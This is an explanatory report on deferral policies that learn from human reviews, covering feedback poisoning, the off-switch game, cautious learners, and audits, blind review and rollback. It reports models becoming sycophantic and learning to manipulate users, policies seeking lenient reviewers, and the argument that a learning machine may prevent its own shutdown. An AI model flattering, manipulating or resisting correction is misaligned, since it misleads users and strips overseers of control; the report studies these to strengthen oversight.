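A system that learns from approval can also change its behaviour to get more of it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, after the model became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a follow-up, it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Trials with a small group of users had looked positive, but some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

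Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a more extreme version in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful or manipulative answers. The models learned to manipulate those users. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such answers, a model could learn to identify them and behave normally with everyone else, so an average over all users would barely show the problem.

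Both cases concern how a model answers rather than how a policy decides when to defer, but they also bear on deferral. If an update makes a model more persuasive without making it more accurate, reviewers approve more of its wrong answers, and the deferral policy defers less. This is the same error as in the three-round example, except that the cause is a change in how the model writes.

A deferral policy that earns a reward for approvals could also learn to seek approvals. Suppose two equally busy reviewers handle the same kind of case, and one approves 95% of the model's answers while the other approves 80%. A policy that chooses the reviewer and maximises approvals will send everything to the first, even if the second is right to object. It might also learn to ask late in the day, when people click faster. Under the cost rule, the aim is to reduce errors, and a correction is as useful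 to the policy as an approval.

### When people give false feedback on purpose

Some people have a reason to mislead a policy. A fraudster may want certain transactions to pass without review, a user may want fewer interruptions, and an employee may want less work in the queue. If the policy updates from their feedback, they can all use that feedback to change its future decisions.

Ordinary bandit algorithms are easy to manipulate. Jun, Li and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) that an attacker who can alter the observed rewards can make UCB choose a particular option almost every time. The total change to the rewards grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, because the algorithm rarely tries the other options once they look bad, which leaves the attacker few rewards to alter.

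Robust bandit algorithms limit the damage from corrupted feedback. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, measure an attack by its total corruption C, which is the largest change to any reward in each round, summed over all rounds. They designed an algorithm that does not require C as an input and whose regret bound worsens in proportion to C. They also proved that an algorithm that performs optimally without an attack cannot avoid this kind of loss.

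Such a guarantee is useful against a short attack. If someone falsifies 50 results in total, the loss stays limited however long the policy runs. But if someone keeps reversing 1% of all results, C grows with the number of cases, and so does the bound on the loss.

These results also assume that the learner sees a reward after every choice. When labels come only from reviews, false approvals do more lasting damage than false rejections. Suppose a policy has 100 honest reviews of a type on which the model is right 60% of the time. Sixty false approvals raise the average to 75%, and the policy stops deferring, so it gets no new labels to correct the average. An attacker can therefore deliberately cause the selective-feedback failure. With KL-PBD's lower bound for 100,000 rounds and a fixed threshold of 75%, the attack would still be possible but would take about 210 false approvals.

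False rejections cause needless reviews, which eventually correct the mistake. If the model is right on 90 of 100 reviewed cases, 21 false rejections are enough to trigger these reviews. While they continue, these reviews take up places in the queue, so other cases that need a review may not get one.

An organisation can make both attacks harder by limiting how much each person's feedback counts. If each person can contribute at most five reviews to an estimate, 60 false approvals require at least 12 people or accounts. The limit also reduces the influence of honest reviewers, so it suits a large group of users better than a team of three specialists.

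## When growing confidence ends deference

A policy can stop requesting reviews even if all the feedback it receives is honest. Each confirmation raises the model's measured accuracy and lowers the expected benefit of the next review, so reviews should become rarer as the policy learns. AI safety researchers have studied when a machine has a reason to let a person overrule it, which is a simpler version of this problem.

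### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine designed to serve a person but uncertain about what the person wants. The machine can immediately take an action whose value to the person is U, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off. Switching off has a value of 0.

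Suppose that asking is free and that the person is rational, meaning that they stop the action exactly when U is negative. Deferring is then worth E[max(U, 0)], the average value when every harmful outcome becomes 0. Without asking, the machine should act if the average value of U is positive and switch off otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The advantage of deferring is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

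which is never negative. It is positive whenever the machine thinks that the action could turn out either good or bad.

If an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, acting without asking is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average. Deferring is worth 9 because the person blocks the harmful cases, an advantage of 5. If the probability of a good result rises to 0.99, acting is worth 9.4 and deferring 9.9, so the advantage falls to 0.5. A review that reduces the total value by 1 is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second, so the machine stops asking. It stops when the probability passes 0.98, the same threshold that the cost rule gives when a wrong answer loses 50 times as much value as a review. The guarantee that deferring never hurts therefore depends on reviews losing no value, as Freedman and Gleave (2022) showed in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*.

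Human error can also end deference, even if asking carries no penalty. Suppose the person wrongly blocks one good action in ten. When 90% of actions are good, these mistakes lower the average value by 0.9, and deferring is still worth 4.1 more than acting. When 99% are good, the mistakes lower it by 0.99 but blocking the harmful actions raises it by only 0.5, so the machine does better by ignoring the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

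Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Designers could make it defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but the extra doubt would make it less useful. They found that this loss was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from.

### When the 99% is wrong

The decision to stop asking depends on the machine's estimate, which biased feedback can inflate. Suppose 10% of actions are harmful, but people approve proposals out of habit and object to only one harmful action in ten. The recorded success rate is then 99%, and a policy that relies on this rate stops asking.

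As with the hasty approvals earlier, ending deference is a mistake if more careful people would handle the deferred cases. With a fully attentive reviewer, it gives up a net benefit of 4 per action.

A confident estimate is also slow to change. After 990 approvals in 1,000 reviews, it would take 11 objections in a row to bring the approval rate below 98%, and a policy that has stopped requesting reviews receives no objections.

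### When the machine knows more than the person

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files. The code works on either the old or the new version of an operating system, but not both. The AI knows which version its code works on, and only the person knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely.

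| Value of running the code | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person can't tell which code it has. The best they can do is approve on the new version and refuse on the old one, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So even if the person is rational and giving feedback is no burden, they can be better off when the AI sometimes acts alone.

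Garber and colleagues found cases in which the AI should defer less when the person has more information. An organisation that gives its reviewers more information should therefore measure how this affects deferral.

### The problem of fully updated deference

In these examples, the machine stops asking because a review isn't worthwhile or the person lacks information. A more troubling argument is that a machine that is learning what people want may have reason to resist correction before it finishes learning. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this argument as a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. Russell's group, which produced the off-switch game, favours machines that are uncertain about their goals.

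In the off-switch game, the machine has a reason to defer because the person's decision reveals something about U. The argument is that the machine might learn the same thing in another way, for example by watching what people do. Once it has learned all it can, the person's decision gives it no new information, so it no longer has a reason to defer. It may still be uncertain about U, but no further observation can resolve that uncertainty, so it acts on its average estimate as if that were a fixed goal. A machine that predicts this may conclude that its best plan is to prevent a shutdown now, finish learning and then act.

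In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the person's decision is the only source of information about the goal. They acknowledged that a machine with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends both on what information the machine can get elsewhere and on how well its uncertainty matches the evidence.

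Losing the incentive to defer would do little harm if the machine had learned the right goal, but that goal may not be among the possibilities it considers. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. It is unsure of the color, so it has a reason to ask, but no answer will make it reconsider the paperclips. In a more ordinary example, from a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an AI convinced that you love vanilla ice cream may treat your request for chocolate as a mistake.

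The machine would have no reason to defer to people if their behavior revealed nothing about the goal. Making their behavior uninformative, so that the machine never finishes learning, would therefore not solve the problem.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes scenarios in which errors in a machine's formula for what people value remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. Carey argues for systems that obey these commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) takes a related approach by giving safety its own goals, separate from the task. These goals have a strict order of priority, and the resulting guarantee doesn't require the machine to be uncertain about what people want (*The Oversight Game*, 2025).

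Only part of this argument applies to the deferral policies described so far, because they do not plan ahead to avoid shutdown. But they can become so confident in a wrong estimate that they stop deferring. The counterpart to Carey's module would be a minimum rate of human review that the policy's estimates cannot lower.

### When ignoring an order helps

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives an order in every round and can either follow it or do something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features. The person knows the weights, and the robot estimates them from past orders. The person usually orders a good action but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability of each order is proportional to

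exp(value of the ordered action/β),

so a larger β means more random orders.

A robot that has a correct model and acts on its average estimate of the weights does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It can recognise a poor order because it combines evidence from many other orders. Always obeying is the best policy only if the person never makes mistakes. People who make more mistakes eventually benefit more from a robot that can disobey, but the robot takes longer to learn from them.

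A wrong model can reverse this result. Suppose a booking assistant's model includes the price of a flight but not its duration. If a user orders a $300 direct flight instead of a $200 flight with two stops, the assistant treats the order as a mistake and books the cheaper flight. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features were much less harmful. They made robots more obedient than necessary, but these robots still did better than robots that always obeyed.

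Milli and colleagues propose a test for features missing from a robot's model. The robot obeys for an initial period (ten rounds in their simulation). For each order, it checks whether it would have chosen the same action if that order were its only evidence. With a complete model, some set of weights can nearly always explain a single order. If the robot often fails to explain orders, its model probably lacks a feature, so it continues to obey. Robots that used this test did better than robots that didn't when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

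Before it reduces reviews, a deferral policy could similarly test whether its features can explain the corrections it has received. It would have to run this test while corrections are still arriving, whereas the robot receives the person's orders even when it doesn't follow them.

### The case for letting reviews decline

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this kind of disobedience is a feature, as Milli and colleagues suggest, or a bug, as Carey argues. The best reply to Carey is that asking less often is a benefit of learning. If 99% of actions really are good, reviewing 10,000 of them costs 10,000 and prevents 100 harmful actions that would have cost 5,000 in total. A policy that kept asking would lose 5,000 overall and take up time that reviewers could spend on harder cases.

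This reply holds only if the 99% is accurate, which it was not for the policy that learned from habitual approvals. It also depends on how much harm a bad action can do. If that harm were 5,000 instead of 50, a review would be worthwhile until the probability of a good result exceeded 99.98%. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 reviews with no harmful actions. If the harm is irreversible, the policy may have no later cases in which to make up the loss.

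### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Low average regret is the wrong goal when one error can end the whole process. Suppose each action has a 0.1% chance of causing irreparable harm. The chance of getting through 10,000 actions safely is then 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. To raise that chance to 99%, the risk per action has to fall to about one in a million.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) measures success by the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. The learner never observes how risky its actions are. It can only ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current case. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. The aim is for regret to approach zero as the planned run gets longer, while the learner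 asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

The learner needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume that what the mentor did in a similar case is nearly as safe in the current one, with an added risk of at most L times the distance between the two cases, where L is a constant.

Their first result is that, despite this assumption, a learner that asks in a shrinking share of rounds becomes almost certain, in the worst case, to cause a catastrophe as the run gets longer, even if the mentor never would. For example, suppose the cases are random points on a line divided into 10,000 sections, and the right action in one section reveals nothing about the others. Over a million rounds, a learner that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. With L = 1, no single guess carries a risk above 1 in 20,000. But about half the guesses are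 wrong, and together they reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 1 in 77,000.

Their positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The algorithm asks questions for two reasons:

- It asks at random, at a fixed rate, and gives more weight to candidate policies that match the answers. This limits how often its choice differs from the mentor's.
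- It asks when the current case is too far from every recorded case in which the mentor took the action it is about to take. This limits how dangerous a wrong choice can be.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) develops a version that asks less often. The table shows how both versions scale over a million rounds, for cases described by n numbers. It omits constants and logarithmic factors, so the figures are not forecasts.

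| n | Share of rounds with a question, 2024 | Share of rounds with a question, 2025 | Size of the risk bound, 2024 | Size of the risk bound, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 37% | 18% | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 0.52 | 0.53 |

With ten numbers per case, the learner asks in more than half the rounds, and the bound still offers little protection. In both versions, random questions are the fastest-growing part of the total. The algorithm sets their rate in advance based on the run's length, so the learner's growing confidence does not reduce it.

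The 2025 paper also proves that a learner can earn nearly as much reward as its mentor when some choices are irreversible. In its example, one action leads to "Heaven", where rewards are high forever, and the other to "Hell", where they are low forever. Once the learner is in Hell, all its actions are equally bad, so evaluating it only from its current position reveals no mistake. Plaut and colleagues instead compare it with a mentor who starts in the same place and makes every choice independently. Over T rounds, a learner that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of T − 1.

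Both papers allow the mentor to be imperfect, but the mentor must follow one fixed policy and answer whenever the learner asks. Reviewers who tire or start to copy the model's suggestions don't follow a fixed policy. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so if the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe, the learner may be too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that without a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the system. Their method also needs an accurate measure of how similar two cases are. The 2025 paper compares this requirement to reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is a major open problem.

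### A pessimistic learner

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make an agent cautious by having it plan for the worst. The agent assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world and updates these probabilities as it observes more. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β, such as 95%. It then looks for the plan with the best expected reward in the least favorable of those models.

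Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor. At each step, it draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It hands the decision to the mentor if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

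Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. They give no rate for either result, so there is no limit on how many questions the agent may need before it matches the mentor. The agent can also surpass the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between two actions by flipping a coin, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

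Their safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, the agent can imagine a world that matches the real one until the event occurs and gives no reward afterward. Until then, both worlds predict the same observations, so no amount of ordinary experience can rule out the imagined one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps this world in mind and either avoids causing the event or leaves the decision to the mentor. The probability that it never causes the event for the first time on its own is at least

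1 − (1 − β)/(c·w),

where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the initial probability of the imagined one divided by w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, a β of 99.99% gives a guarantee of 90%, while a β of 99.9% gives none.

The proof assumes that the true world and the mentor's policy are both among the possibilities the agent considers. To make that assumption safe, the agent must consider a huge range of models, which makes the calculations intractable in general. The safety guarantee also covers only unprecedented harms, so if the mentor has already caused some kind of harm once, the theorem does not rule out the agent causing it again.

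## Audits, limits and rollback for a policy that keeps learning

Guarantees for cautious learners assume either a mentor who never changes or calculations that nobody can carry out in practice. An organisation that runs a deferral policy therefore also needs checks that do not depend on the policy's own estimates. It can apply them when the policy decides, when a person responds, when the system records the result and when an update goes live.

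### Cases that learning cannot change

The simplest safeguard is a list of cases that always go to a person, whatever the policy has learned. Suppose a wrong answer about a child's drug dose does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, and each review counts as a loss of 0.25 ordinary errors. If the reviewer is a specialist who catches every error, the policy should defer these questions when the model's accuracy is below 1 − 0.25/100 = 99.75%. The model is right 99% of the time, so the policy should defer them all. But if the policy learns from users who miss nine errors in ten, it will estimate the model's accuracy at 99.9% and stop deferring. Over 500 questions, accepting the model's answers loses the equivalent of 500 ordinary errors on average, while sending them to the specialist would lose 125.

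A fixed rule prevents this mistake, but it stays in force even when it is no longer needed. If the model improves until it really is right 99.9% of the time, accepting the 500 answers would lose only 50, so the rule wastes 75. The rule also fails when the system doesn't recognise that a case belongs to the category, as happened with some of the forbidden tools in Yan's simulation.

A minimum deferral rate covers cases that nobody thought to list. It has to apply to each type of case separately, and the system has to pick cases at random to meet it. A single minimum for the whole policy does little. If the policy has to defer at least 10% of all cases and already defers 30% because one type is hard, it meets the requirement without any human review of the types it accepts.

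These reviews also need room in the queue. KL-PBD accepts every case when the queue is full, so a busy period could push reviews below the minimum. A priority queue like Lykouris and Weng's is one way to reserve capacity for them. A high minimum can also make reviewers less careful, because most of the extra cases will be fine and approval may become a habit.

### Random audits of accepted cases

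An audit is a review of an accepted case that the system picks at random with a known probability. If the policy accepts N cases and audits case i with probability p_i, the estimated error rate among accepted cases is

(1/N) × the sum of e_i/p_i over all audited cases,

where e_i is 1 if the model's answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. At an audit rate of 2%, each error found counts as 50, since it stands for the errors that nobody looked at.

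Suppose the policy accepts 50,000 cases and sends 2% of them, about 1,000, to auditors. If the auditors find 40 errors, the estimated total is 40/0.02 = 2,000 wrong answers, or 4% of accepted cases, with a 95% margin of about ±1.2 percentage points. The audits cost 250 in the running example, or 210 if auditors can correct the 40 errors before anyone uses the answers.

Audits are the most direct remedy for the selective-feedback failure because they keep producing labels for accepted cases. In the earlier example, where three lucky reviews ended all deferral, the mistake added 1,500 to the regret over 10,000 cases. If 2% of accepted cases were audited and the results fed into the same running average, the policy would accept about 590 of these cases on average before it settled on deferring them, adding about 90 to the regret.

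Audits can still miss a high error rate in a small group. A group of 500 among the accepted cases gets about ten audits. If all ten find that the answer was right, the true error rate could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate ten audits in a row would find no error about 5% of the time. The policy should accept cases only when their error rate is below 25%, so ten audits without an error can't establish that it was right to accept this group.

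Auditing the group at 20% instead gives 100 reviews, and finding no errors in them would rule out an error rate above about 3%. Because the groups are then audited at different rates, estimating the overall error rate requires the recorded audit probabilities. Suppose those 100 audits find 20 errors, and 990 audits of the other 49,500 cases find 40. Dividing each error count by its audit probability gives an estimate of 20/0.20 + 40/0.02 = 2,100 wrong answers, or 4.2% of all cases. Dividing 60 errors by 1,090 audits gives 5.5%, which is too high because the group with the higher error rate is overrepresented in the audits.

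### Why audits need more careful review

An audit by the same reviewers working in the same way will repeat the errors it is supposed to find. If they miss half of the model's wrong answers, the audit will report an error rate of about 2% when the true rate is 4%. That result will agree with the policy's records, which makes it look like independent confirmation.

Wrongly overturned answers matter more in audits too, because errors are rarer among accepted cases. Suppose auditors overturn 2% of right answers. On deferred cases with an error rate of 35%, this adds 1.3 points to the measured error rate, which hardly matters. On accepted cases with an error rate of 4%, it adds 1.9 points, which raises the measured rate by almost half.

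Fewer, more thorough audits are therefore better. If a thorough audit takes three times as long, the organisation can do 333 in the time it would take to do 1,000 careless ones. The margin of error widens from 1.2 to 2.1 points, so the result is typically 4% plus or minus 2.1. The 1,000 careless audits would give 2% plus or minus 0.9, a narrower range that excludes the true value. The organisation could make audits more thorough by giving auditors more time, getting a second independent opinion or waiting for the true outcome. Only the true outcome exposes a misconception that all the auditors share.

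### Blind reviews and test cases

In a blind review, the reviewer gives an answer before seeing the model's. This prevents anchoring, but the reviewer loses the model's help and usually needs more time. A compromise is to hide the model's answer in a random share of reviews and compare the results with the rest.

In the three-round example, reviewers who saw the model's answer missed half its errors. Suppose the organisation had hidden the answer in 60 of the first 300 reviews. On average, reviewers would have disagreed with the model in 35% of the blind reviews and 17.5% of the others. This gap of 17.5 points has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the organisation could probably have detected it before the policy's first update. The policy could then have learned from the blind reviews alone, though with a fifth as many labels.

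Blind review works only if reviewers can't tell from the case what the model decided. Reviewers who know that deferred cases are the ones the model found hard may judge them differently, so deferred and audited cases should arrive in one unlabelled queue. Blind review also doesn't suit coding agents such as Hedwig, because the developer has to see the proposed action to judge it.

To check reviewers directly, the organisation puts test cases with known answers into the queue, some of them with a wrong answer from the model, and measures how many errors each reviewer catches. The results give the error rates a and b used in the earlier correction formula. Estimating these rates precisely takes many test cases. If a reviewer catches half of 50 planted errors, the margin of error is 14 percentage points either way.

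The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants caught swapped digits far more often than errors about the reporting rules, so a test that planted only swapped digits would make reviewers look reliable even if most of the model's real errors concerned the rules.

Test results must stay out of the policy's records of the model. Suppose 100 of 2,000 reviews contain planted errors, reviewers catch them all, and the model is right on 80% of the genuine cases. If the system attributes the planted errors to the model, the model's measured accuracy falls to 76%, just above the threshold.

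### What the system has to record

All these estimates depend on accurate logs. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes Microsoft's Decision Service, which used contextual bandits to choose news stories for the MSN homepage, among other things. The paper also measures how much common logging faults distort learning.

They introduced one fault at a time into a randomly chosen 80% of a day's MSN data and trained a policy on the result. They then compared two estimates of the policy's performance, one from the faulty data and one from the remaining 20%. With correct data, the two differed by at most 5%. The middle column gives a similar fault in a deferral system.

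| Fault in the news data | Similar fault in deferral | Factor by which the estimates differed |
|---|---|---|
| Editors replaced 10% of the choices, but the log kept the old probabilities | A manager sends accepted cases to review, and the log treats them as random audits | 3.0 |
| The log included the chosen action as a feature | The log has a "reviewer's name" field that is filled in only for deferred cases | 8.7 |
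| Browsing history changed after the decision in 20% of cases | The log stores a patient's updated record instead of the one the policy used | 1.2 |
| Demographic features disappeared | A database failure removes the patient's age | 2.4 |
| Clicks on two popular stories arrived before the rest | Confirmations arrive before corrections | 1.3 |

A wrong probability can similarly distort an audit. Suppose 1,000 random audits find 40 errors, and reviewers find 50 more in 100 suspicious cases picked by a manager. Each of those 50 errors should count once, which puts the error rate at about 4.1%. If they are logged with the random audit probability of 2%, each counts as 50 errors and the estimate rises to 9%.

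To prevent these faults, the Decision Service records the features, the action and its probability when it makes the decision. It also waits a fixed time (ten minutes at MSN) before releasing any result to the learner, so that fast results don't arrive first. If no click has come by then, it records a default value such as zero.

The fixed wait would also suit a review queue, but the default value would not. No click within ten minutes is fairly good evidence that a reader was not interested, but a reviewer who has sent no correction by the deadline may still be working on a hard case. The system should therefore record the result as missing, not as an approval. The deadline also has to be long enough for most corrections to arrive. The factors in the table come from news recommendations and may be larger or smaller for deferral.

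### Limits on one update or one reviewer

A limit on updates keeps a single piece of feedback from changing the policy too much. In the Hedwig example, one approval raised the score for API changes from 0.14 to 0.28, which was enough to end the check-ins. If one decision could raise a score by at most 0.02, ending the check-ins would take three approvals.

A limit on each reviewer's share of the evidence works in a similar way. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time, and one reviewer who approves everything supplies 60% of the labels. If the other reviewers make no mistakes, the measured accuracy is 84% and the policy accepts the model's output. Limiting each reviewer to a third of the total weight lowers the measured accuracy to 73%, and the policy correctly defers. But if several reviewers who together supply half the labels approve everything, the measured accuracy is 80%, and the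 same limit may not lower it.

An organisation can also limit how quickly reviews decline, for example by letting the share of cases of a given type that the policy defers fall by at most ten percentage points a week. For a type with 1,000 cases a week on which the model is right 95% of the time, this limit causes 4,500 unnecessary reviews over nine weeks, a loss of 900. If the policy has overestimated the model, the first week still brings 900 reviews, but 100 would be enough to tell an accuracy of 60% from one of 95%, and a random audit of 10% of cases would have provided those. The limit mainly gives people time to notice problems that reviews don't reveal.

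Limits on how much the policy can change per round do not stop a steady bias. In the three-round example, the policy stopped deferring one more type each round, so a limit of one type per round would have made no difference.

Increases in deferral may need a limit as well. When Ndichu and colleagues updated their alert model from randomly chosen labels, it flagged almost every harmless event on one dataset. A cap on new deferrals would keep such an update from overloading the queue, but it would also slow the response to a real rise in errors.

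### Evaluating a new policy on logged decisions

Before it releases an updated policy, an organisation can estimate how the new policy would have done on past cases. The standard method is inverse propensity scoring. Agarwal and colleagues give it as

(1/N) × the sum of 1{π(x_i) = a_i} · r_i/p_i,

where π is the new policy, x_i describes case i, a_i is the action taken at the time, r_i is the reward and p_i is the recorded probability of that action. The term 1{…} is 1 if the new policy would have done the same thing and 0 otherwise. The estimate therefore uses only cases on which the two agree, and gives more weight to actions that were unlikely.

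With review-only feedback, the formula needs a change, because an accepted case has no recorded result unless someone audits it. On the other hand, a review by a perfect reviewer shows what either action would have cost. The new policy's average cost is then estimated by

(1/N) × the sum of c_i(π)/p_i over all reviewed cases,

where c_i(π) is 0.25 if the new policy would defer the case, 1 if it would accept a wrong answer and 0 if it would accept a right one. Here p_i is the probability that the case got a review: 1 if the old policy deferred it and 0.02 if it was open to a 2% audit.

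Suppose the new policy accepts 2,000 cases that the old policy deferred, and reviewers found 300 wrong answers among them. This saves 500 in reviews and adds 300 in errors, a gain of 200. The new policy also defers 1,000 cases that the old policy accepted. Auditors checked 20 of those and found 6 errors, which suggests about 300 errors in all 1,000. Deferring these cases adds 250 in reviews and prevents an estimated 300 in errors, a gain of 50, but with only 20 audits that estimate could be off by about 200 in either direction.

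Error estimates from the log are therefore precise for cases the old policy sent to reviewers and imprecise for cases it accepted, which is where the selective-feedback failure occurs. Without audits, the log can't be used to estimate errors among accepted cases at all. If the old policy accepted 5,000 cases of some type without auditing any, and 40% of the answers were wrong, the estimate leaves out all 2,000 errors. Any new policy that keeps accepting these cases will then look better than it is.

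The same limit applies to logs of human decisions. In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) use past human choices and their results to train a router that sends each case to a person or an AI. If a lender always offered one kind of customer the same interest rate, the log can't show how those customers would have responded to another. Gao and colleagues suggest that consistent choices can reflect expertise, which a system can use to fill the gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues' simulation showed that this fails when all the experts consistently apply the same bias. Gao and colleagues' router sends cases unlike those in the log to people.

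Reviewing every case for a period avoids the problem. Microsoft's cloud service did something similar by always waiting ten minutes before acting on a machine that had stopped responding. The service logged which machines recovered and when, so Agarwal and colleagues could calculate the result of any shorter wait. They estimated that a learned policy would reduce wasted time by 19%. They also noted that the new policy would end this supply of data, because acting on a machine immediately leaves no record of whether it would have recovered.

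The same log can be used to compare many candidate policies. According to Agarwal and colleagues' formula, the 95% margin that covers 1,000 candidates together is at most about 3.3 times as wide as the margin for one. But the log describes past conditions. If a new policy doubles the number of deferrals, reviewers will have longer queues and may get more tired, and the old data won't show these effects.

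### Trials and rollback

In a parallel trial, the new policy receives live cases and records what it would do, while the old one still makes every decision. The trial can reveal software faults and an unexpected number of deferrals without putting anyone at risk. It can't show how reviewers will respond to the new workload.

The next step is to let the new policy decide a random share of cases. With 1,000 careful audits for each policy and error rates near 4%, the measured difference in error rates has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the audits can detect an increase from 4% to 8% but not from 4% to 5%. If both policies use the same reviewers, extra deferrals by one also delay cases from the other, which can hide the difference between them.

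If the new policy does badly, the organisation must be able to restore the old one. The Decision Service stores each version of a policy under its own number and records that number with every decision. It also saves the order in which the learner processed the data, so engineers can reproduce an update exactly. Agarwal and colleagues propose an automatic rollback when a policy falls too far behind the estimated performance of its predecessor. Several of their users planned to install alerts based on such estimates but had not yet done so.

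Rollback limits damage, but only after some has occurred. Suppose the error rate among accepted cases rises from 4% to 8%, and the organisation restores the old policy if 500 audits find more than 30 errors. It would detect the increase about 94% of the time. But if it audits 2% of accepted cases, it needs 25,000 of them to complete 500 audits, and about 1,000 extra wrong answers will have gone out by then.

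The old version may also be out of date. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN data and left it unchanged, it earned 73% as many clicks on the second day as a policy trained on that day's data, and 46% as many on the third. News changes faster than most deferral tasks, but a deferral policy trained before a model upgrade could be just as outdated.

Restoring an earlier policy leaves the feedback records, the reviewers' habits and the staffing levels as they were. If false approvals caused the problem and remain in the records, the next update will repeat the mistake, so the organisation has to remove them and recalculate the policy. Reviewers who have got used to approving answers will keep doing so. If the organisation has cut its review staff because deferrals fell, it may have nobody to handle the cases that the restored policy defers.

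### Which safeguards researchers have tested

Researchers have tested some of these safeguards on deferral or similar tasks, while others come from recommendation systems and general software practice.

| Safeguard | Closest test | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Ghasemi and Crowley's bandit and Gangrade and colleagues' random abstentions | Simulated feedback or datasets with known labels |
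| Minimum deferral rate | Zhang and colleagues' lower limit on deferrals | Simulated reviewers, and the limit served to manage workload |
| Fixed categories | Yan's study with 113 people | Imagined tasks and no learning |
| Blind review | Schroeder and colleagues' comparison of labels made with and without suggestions | No policy learned from the labels |
| Test cases | Anthropic's planted commands, with 1,053 testers | The results did not change any policy |
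| Evaluation on logged data | Gao and colleagues, with real and simulated human decisions | The router learned offline |
| Live trial | Agarwal and colleagues, on MSN | News stories, not deferral |
| Limits on updates, rollback | None on a deferral policy | Borrowed from other systems |

None of these tests combined real reviewers with a deferral policy that kept learning from them. The evidence is strongest for random audits, because theory and simulations both show that some failures can't be detected without them. It is less certain how often real auditors would catch those failures.

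### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops only in systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take appropriate measures against any such loops. The article also calls for protection against data poisoning, which would include false approvals from an attacker.

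According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum uses. Outside those exceptions, a deferral policy must always send these matches to human reviewers, whatever it learns from feedback.

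Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard than blind review. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies shortcomings in Article 15. Neither paper sets an audit rate or a minimum deferral rate.

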